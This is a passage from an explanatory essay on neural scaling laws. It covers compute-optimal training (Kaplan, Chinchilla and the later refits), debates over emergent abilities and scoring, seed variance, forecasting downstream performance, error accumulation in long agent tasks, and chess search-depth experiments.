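To get the last figure, suppose compute grows by a factor of $k$. Halving the loss requires $k^{-0.05} = 1/2$, so $k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. On books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, loss was a little higher but fell in parallel. The network's shape hardly affected loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. As the cups problem illustrates, though, depth can help more on some tasks than loss on ordinary text suggests.

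These power laws predict that loss keeps falling toward zero, so they can't hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their equations contradicted each other. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on parameters and increasing the number of tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. With so little new data, loss should eventually fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$, but the compute law predicted $C^{-0.05}$. The two curves crossed at roughly $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{12}$ tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that by that point a model might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

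### A formula with a floor

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens.
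- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. $A$ sets how large this term is and $\alpha$ how fast it shrinks.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. $B$ and $\beta$ play the same roles here.

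Training takes about $6ND$ operations. The value of $N$ that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute $C$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which is close to the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.73. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2.

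DeepMind's researchers tested the advice against their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Although Chinchilla had only a quarter as many parameters, it scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, answering 67.6% correctly compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

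The new recommendation also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues found. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, the data-limited loss falls as $C^{-0.048}$, almost as fast as the compute law requires.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters. Developers normally reduce it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the rate had fallen, which made short runs look worse than necessary. They also left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. That table makes up about 37% of the smallest Chinchilla-series model and about 1% of the largest, so leaving it out changes the apparent size of small models far more than large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal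 Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which including these parameters raised the fitted exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

Developers now mostly follow neither set of advice. Because a smaller model is cheaper to run, they often train one for far longer than would be efficient if only the cost of training mattered, sometimes on about 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20.

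### Errors in the fit

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Implied best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | about 70 |
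| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the value it was minimising so small that it stopped before reaching the best answer, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded $\beta$ down to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The paper's confidence interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, pointed to the error because an interval that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. With the corrected constants, the formula agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

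Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous, by up to 15.2% for some models. Which count they used made little difference, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. But when they added or subtracted a constant from every model's size, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the estimated floor from 1.57 to 1.90. The recommended ratio is therefore more secure than the fitted constants, though it too becomes uncertain far outside the data. For training runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

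The form of the equation is uncertain too. In the Hoffmann formula, extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount however much training text there is. Kaplan and colleagues had used an equation in which the effects of parameters and text interact, and *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with Hoffmann-style exponents. On one set of training runs, its errors were about a third as large as the Hoffmann formula's for larger models and less than half as large for more data, but hardly any smaller at the farthest extrapolation. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, warn that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests that the functional form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. The evidence that loss falls smoothly and with diminishing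 returns is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

### What ten times the parameters buys

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's parameter term is $482/(7\times10^{10})^{0.348}$, or about 0.081, and its data term is about 0.075. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of 1.974. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, has a parameter term $10^{-0.348} = 0.45$ times as large and the same data term and floor.

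| Model | Compute | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the tokens | 10 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 3.2 times as much of each | 10 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| Unlimited parameters, same tokens | unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.045, or 2.3%. The next tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.020, and without more text the total reduction could never exceed 0.081. With the amount of text fixed, the returns to parameters have a ceiling, so they are less than logarithmic. Splitting the extra compute evenly between parameters and text lowers the loss more than using it all on either one, though at this point not by much.

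The estimated room for improvement depends heavily on the fit. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor with the published constants, but only 0.16 above it with the refit.

### Ord's case that returns are poor

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, Ord argues that people have misread these curves as evidence that AI scales well. The axes of the 2020 graphs are cropped to fit the data, so the lines run from corner to corner and their steepness is meaningless. On the compute graph, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a million-fold. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord says that in most areas of life, needing that kind of increase for each visible improvement would prove that an approach was scaling badly. He accepts that the trends are impressively smooth and long-lasting, but thinks they show only that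 scaling is predictable. He also points out that Chinchilla's loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, which he takes to mean that returns are even worse than a power law.

The bend is weaker evidence than it seems, because any curve that approaches a floor bends like that on logarithmic axes, even if the part above the floor is an exact power law. According to the refit, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.178}$ when compute is divided well between model size and training data, where the exponent is $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 49 times the compute, not a million times. Chinchilla's total loss could never halve, because half of it would be below the floor.

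Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to prefer the distance from the floor. Adding a string of random tokens to every passage in the test would raise every model's average loss by the same amount and shrink the percentage differences between models, although none of the models had changed. Ord's measure of accuracy, the reciprocal of the total loss, has this problem because it depends on how much of the text is unpredictable. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute removes 2.7% of the total loss, but about a third of the loss above the floor.

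A small drop in the average loss can also hide a large change on a few tokens. Suppose predicting one token in a thousand requires following a difficult argument, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by $\ln 90$, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. That is less than a tenth of the drop from tenfold compute in the table. Pachocki of OpenAI reports groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. This is consistent with the larger leaps Pachocki expects as loss nears the floor.

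The same drop of 0.0045 could just as well come from slightly better guesses at thousands of common words. The reply therefore shows that small reductions in loss *can* bring large gains in ability, but only tests of ability can show how often they do. It also depends on a floor that nobody has measured, as Pachocki acknowledges. Even when loss is measured from that floor, returns diminish quickly. Ability would have to grow as roughly the 5.6th power of the reciprocal of the loss above the floor to keep pace with compute, which is possible, but nothing in a loss curve suggests it.

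Ord seems right that each further gain in prediction accuracy takes a steeply increasing amount of compute, and he grants that the real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures. He thinks AI developers found the 2020 results so exciting because compute could still grow thousands of times over before it exceeded what a large company could afford, and because the possible benefits were enormous.

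### When text runs short

The advice to increase parameters and tokens together assumes a supply of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

The Hoffmann formula gives an estimate of how far extra parameters could make up for missing text. In a model that divides its compute optimally between parameters and text, the parameter term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. With unlimited parameters, that term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ before the loss returns to where it was. This reduces the text needed by a factor of $(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 8.5 with the original published constants and 7 with the refit. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel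 puts the figure at about ten. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The conclusion is plausible, but the calculation applies the formula at a ratio of parameters to text where it is known to fit badly.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. In their model, $n$ passes over $U$ unique tokens are worth

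$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1-e^{-(n-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

tokens of new text, where $R^*$ measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. If $R^*$ is 15, for example, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and sixteen passes 10.5 times. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out, the total can never exceed $1+R^*$ times the unique text, or 16 times in this example.

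In practice, repeating the training text too many times makes a model worse. Kim and colleagues set no limit on compute but used only 200 million tokens, which happens to be about Patel's figure for a human childhood. With standard settings, the models eventually overfitted, meaning they learned the peculiarities of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

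The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero during training. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with size, as $3.43 + 0.05/N^{1.02}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. With an exponent of 1.02, each doubling of parameters halves the excess over 3.43, a much faster decline than Chinchilla's exponent of 0.35 gives. However, the excess is only about 0.035 at 1.4 billion parameters, so larger models could lower the loss by no more than that.

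Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This is an unusual case in which several small systems are a better use of resources than one large one, even though the work doesn't divide into separate pieces. They estimated that combining larger models, averaging and better settings could match the standard recipe's best result with 5.17 times less text. One 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight models kept 83% of the benefit. The estimated limits come from curves fitted to only a few model sizes. Kim and colleagues predict that the savings persist with more text, but their main experiments used perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the text that leading models train on, so applying the prediction to those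 models requires a long extrapolation.

Several researchers have since rewritten the formula for scarce data. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, notes that the Hoffmann version predicts an infinite loss as the amount of text approaches zero, though a model that has learned nothing can still guess, which gives a finite loss. The Hoffmann version also cannot represent overfitting or distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting and find that strong weight decay reduces it by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that an equation in which parameters and data interact fits better than the Hoffmann formula when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. The law for loss therefore depends on the training recipe, to the point that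 changing one setting can determine whether a larger model is better or worse.

### Better text and better models

Most scaling experiments hold the recipe fixed, but developers change it every year. In an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better training text from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to $10^{19}$ operations. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

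At $10^{19}$ operations, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the reductions in compute don't multiply. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between improvements to the transformer.

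The result probably understates the importance of model research. GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and Patel and Han think new architectures and training methods contributed mainly by making such large runs possible. Careful selection of text may also matter more for a small model, which has little capacity to waste. The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on questions written in ordinary English than models trained on the older OpenWebText.

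If better text was the larger source of progress, some of that progress may be hard to repeat. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and sorting a fixed archive more carefully can yield only limited gains. Synthetic text might get around that limit, and AI developers already use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test it.

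## Training experiments that measure success on tasks

Researchers also test a series of models on tasks such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or writing programs, because lower prediction error matters mainly if it helps a model do something. Plots of these scores against model size are much less regular than the loss curves. Some scores climb steadily and a few fall, while others stay at the level of guessing as compute grows by several orders of magnitude and then rise sharply. The sharp rises started a dispute about whether the models change suddenly or only their scores do.

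### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of sharp rises in performance from earlier studies. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In most cases, testers showed a model a few solved examples before asking a new question. The table gives the smallest model that did clearly better than guessing on a task or benefited from a technique.

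| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Benefiting from written reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | $1.3\times10^{23}$ |
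| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |

The last row shows that a flat curve can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on this task when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM had the same general design but succeeded once Google had trained it with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

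Wei and colleagues noted that better data or training can lower these sizes, as Chinchilla's results on MMLU illustrate, so they didn't consider them fixed properties of the abilities. They also noted that some of the jumps might come from the scoring. If a long answer earns credit only when every character is right, steady improvement on parts of the answer can produce a sudden jump in the score. On six of the emergent tasks, the models' loss on the correct answer was already falling while their scores were still near chance. But jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, so Wei and colleagues considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best.

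### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this caveat into a general explanation. As in the earlier calculation for answers of several tokens, a model that gets each of $k$ steps right with independent probability $p$ gets the whole answer right with probability $p^k$. For an answer with 20 steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
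|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 17 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Accuracy on each step rises by less than a quarter over the whole table, but the chance of a perfect answer rises about 70-fold. Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets most steps right can still look as if it completely lacks the ability. A model with 80% accuracy on each step would score zero on more than half of 50-question tests, and one with 70% accuracy would average about one correct answer per 1,250 questions.

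Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way, because a model usually earns a point only if it assigns the highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 45% to 55% moves the score from zero to one. If the probability passes 50% on many such questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps too.

A strict threshold would remain under any scoring method, so the objection implies that small models have some ability even when they appear to have none. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With enough test questions, even the smallest version did better than chance. When they counted how many characters of each answer needed correcting, instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance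 improved smoothly with size.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests with 39 preferred scoring methods, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, since these are also the obvious ways to score most tests. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence that apparent emergence depends on the scoring method, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

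The objection shows that a jump in a score doesn't have to mean a jump in the model, but not that the smooth score is the one that matters. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from four right digits out of five, and a program with one wrong line may not run. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the notion of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. It would be more useful for forecasters to know whether some jumps remain on every reasonable score.

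### Jumps that remain on other scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more text.

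On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. This looks more like a change in slope than a sudden jump, but someone who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no trend from which to predict the improvement. OpenAI likewise says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities its own models would show at a given loss.

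To answer the scoring objection, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that models gave to the right option, also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores $0.75^2 + 3\times0.25^2 = 0.75$. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

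This matters for the scoring objection because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's sudden improvements were really gradual. Some of that gradual improvement may have been a decline in misplaced confidence. The value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. They also didn't rescore the maths problems, so their evidence against the scoring objection comes only from the multiple-choice exams.

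### Identical models, different results

Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is the same. Most scaling studies train one model of each size, which makes it impossible to tell how much of a jump in performance is due to size and how much to luck.

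In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with few models in between. The models in one cluster had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while those in the other had not.

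To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose a model scores 90% if it acquires a skill and 0% if it doesn't, and that larger models are more likely to acquire it.

| Relative size | Runs that acquire the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

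The average score over many seeds rises smoothly with model size, but the most common score jumps, and no individual model improves smoothly. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 55% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, at a size that depends partly on luck. In most other cases, the score jumps, falls back and jumps again.

In the addition experiment, too, the most common accuracy rose abruptly at a certain size, but the average and the share of successful runs changed more gradually. There was also a true threshold at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, where successful runs first appeared quite suddenly (a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side). Most runs didn't succeed until the models were considerably larger, so a study with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

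The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so they weren't a product of all-or-nothing scoring. The team found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored 25% or more, while others scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher.

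Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden jumps in MMLU scores mainly to models learning the multiple-choice format, so a model may have learned many of the answers before its score rises. This could partly explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions, but not why maths word problems, which have no options to choose from, had a threshold at the same loss.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models as they acquired a skill. It used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In each run that learned the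 task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads in the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one. This alone recovered most of the improvement. The model had therefore acquired heads that find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it, which fits the quantization theory's assumption that a network either has a piece of knowledge or lacks it. The size at which a skill appears also depends on the architecture. On an artificial task that required complex attention patterns, a network that combined tokens without attention learned the right pattern far more efficiently than a transformer.

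The random seed doesn't affect everything this strongly. In fifty training runs with Pythia models, *PolyPythias* (2025) found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds and that test performance scaled predictably. Zhao and colleagues found that losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. The split seems to affect particular skills. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has trained a leading model 80 times to see whether its newest abilities depend on the seed.

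### How well small models predict large ones

OpenAI used much smaller models to successfully predict properties of GPT-4, including its results on a set of short programming problems. The company extrapolated the average of $-\log(\text{pass rate})$ instead of the pass rate. In the example with 20 steps, the pass rate is $p^{20}$, and $-\ln(p^{20})$ is about 20 times the error rate on a single step. If that error rate falls as a power of compute, so does the transformed score, and the apparent jump disappears. The method only works on problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

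In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often such forecasts should work by checking whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve when plotted against loss. The scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

Apparently minor choices also changed the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two collections of training text seemed better. This result limits Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which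 they established for a single mixture of text.

The 39% probably underestimates the share of tasks that are predictable in principle. In one study, the BoolQ test showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared when the range was wider. Some of the other 28 tasks might also look regular over a wider range. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions. Even so, someone who picks a task and trains a few small models can't assume the scores will follow a simple curve.

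A more flexible formula can help. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws into one curve. With one join, or "break", it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

- $y$ is the error or other score, and $x$ is the size.
- $a$ is the limit that the score approaches, and $b$ sets the height of the curve.
- $d$ is the size at which the break occurs.
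- $c_0$ is the exponent well before the break, and $c_0 + c_1$ is the exponent well after it.
- $f$ sets how gradual the break is. A small $f$ makes it sharp.

Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four older ones to the smaller training runs in a public collection, then compared how accurately each predicted the larger runs. Their formula was the most accurate on 15 of the 20 language tasks, and no other formula was best on more than two.

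But a formula that fits a break can't necessarily predict it from smaller runs. If $f = 0.2$ and $c_1 = 2$, the break is fairly sharp. At a tenth of the size where it occurs, the bracket differs from 1 by only one part in 100,000, which changes the predicted value by about four parts in a million, too little for any realistic experiment to detect. When Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples, and their forecasts were accurate only if they included runs with at least 720. Each point was the average of more than a thousand seeds, so averaging over seeds doesn't always remove a sharp bend.

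Some newer forecasting methods use more than the final scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This average can hide large errors on the few tasks where scores jump, which are often the tasks where forecasts matter most.

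*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) studies tasks on which small models score near zero. The method gives the models hints until they sometimes succeed, and measures how accuracy depends on the amount of help and the size of the model. It then uses that relation to predict how well a larger model will do without hints. These forecasts were reliable on benchmarks where the small models scored zero, while a curve fitted only to their scores without hints overestimated the improvement. Weak models may therefore show measurable progress toward an ability before they can use it unaided. The method may not work for an ability that nobody has thought to test, because someone first has to write the questions and the hints.

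### When larger models do worse

Scores sometimes fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. This can happen when a task rewards something other than good prediction of ordinary text. For example, a question might ask for a famous proverb with a different last word. A small model may not know the proverb, while a larger one knows it well and may be more likely to give the usual ending, which is the best prediction in ordinary text but the wrong answer to this question.

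Differences between seeds can also produce a decline. On an artificial counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs learned the skill, even though average accuracy kept rising among the runs that did. Widening the network reduced performance on this task, while adding layers improved it.

A downward trend is no safer to extrapolate than a flat one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work on U-shaped scaling, in which scores first fall and then recover as models grow. Wei and colleagues describe a similar reversal when models are trained to follow written instructions. The training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with roughly 100 billion. A developer who had tried the method only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

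### From accurate steps to long tasks

The arithmetic behind the scoring objection also has a more optimistic use, as in the earlier calculation of time horizons. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a version for any required success rate $s$. If $p$ is the accuracy on each step, the number of steps a model can complete is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

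| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A small gain in accuracy increases the length of task a model can complete by far more when the model is already accurate. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90%, about 8 steps at 99%, and 347 steps at 99.8%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to be slowing on tests made of short questions while the length of task that models can complete is growing quickly.

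The formula explains why a small gain in accuracy can be valuable, but not how much compute that gain requires, so returns to compute may still be low. If the error rate on each step fell as $C^{-0.178}$, like Chinchilla's loss above its floor, ten times the compute would make the tasks only 1.5 times as long. Task length grows in proportion to compute only if the error rate falls in inverse proportion to compute.

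Sinha and colleagues tested how model size affects performance on a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common words paired with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. A test of only the first turn would therefore have shown almost no return to size. Sinha and colleagues didn't try to fit a scaling law, as they had at most four sizes in each family.

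By the fifteenth turn, even the best of these models had lost the correct total in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. The models became less accurate as the task went on, which violates the formula's first assumption, that every step has the same, independent chance of success.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, probably because a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a record of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. Larger models handled a long error-free record better, but not one full of mistakes. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models that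 reasoned before each answer.

Dependence between errors can also make long tasks easier than the formula implies. Suppose two models each get 99% of steps right, but one fails on random steps while the other fails on every step of 1% of tasks and never on the rest. On tasks with 100 steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 99%. Real agents (models that act over many steps with tools) don't seem to fit either extreme. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews evidence that their failures cluster at particular stages of a task, and that signs of trouble appear in coding agents' work before they fail.

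The formula also assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. If a model finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 to 693 steps. But agents have often been poor at finding and repairing their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in runs that hinged on a single first mistake, agents never noticed it in 38.5% of cases and never recovered in 69.5%.

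In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample excluded successful runs in which agents had repaired their mistakes, so it can't show how often agents recover overall. The results do suggest that agents could have avoided many of the failures with information they already had. If so, a developer could help a system complete longer tasks by improving how it checks its work, even if its accuracy on each step stays the same.

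## Experiments with games, thinking time and reinforcement learning

A system can also get better results by using more computation on each problem, without changing its parameters. Chess programmers measured this return decades before language models existed. Games suit such measurements because wins are easy to count and two versions of one program can play each other thousands of times.

### Searching deeper in chess

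A chess program lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on, and evaluates the positions it reaches. A ply is one move by one side. With ten possible moves at each turn, searching four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and searching six means evaluating a million. Search depth therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the computing used.

In 1982 Ken Thompson had Belle, then the champion chess machine, play against versions of itself that searched one ply less deeply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply between three and eight added 246 Elo points on average, and the gain showed no sign of declining. A second experiment in 1983 found 217 points per ply. If each extra ply took six times as much computing, for example, 246 points per ply would be about 316 points per tenfold increase in computing.

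But Thompson's matches had only 20 games each, so a score of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points. The true difference in strength could be anywhere from about 90 Elo points to more than 600. Heinz estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to show whether returns diminish, and then played seven such matches between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6.

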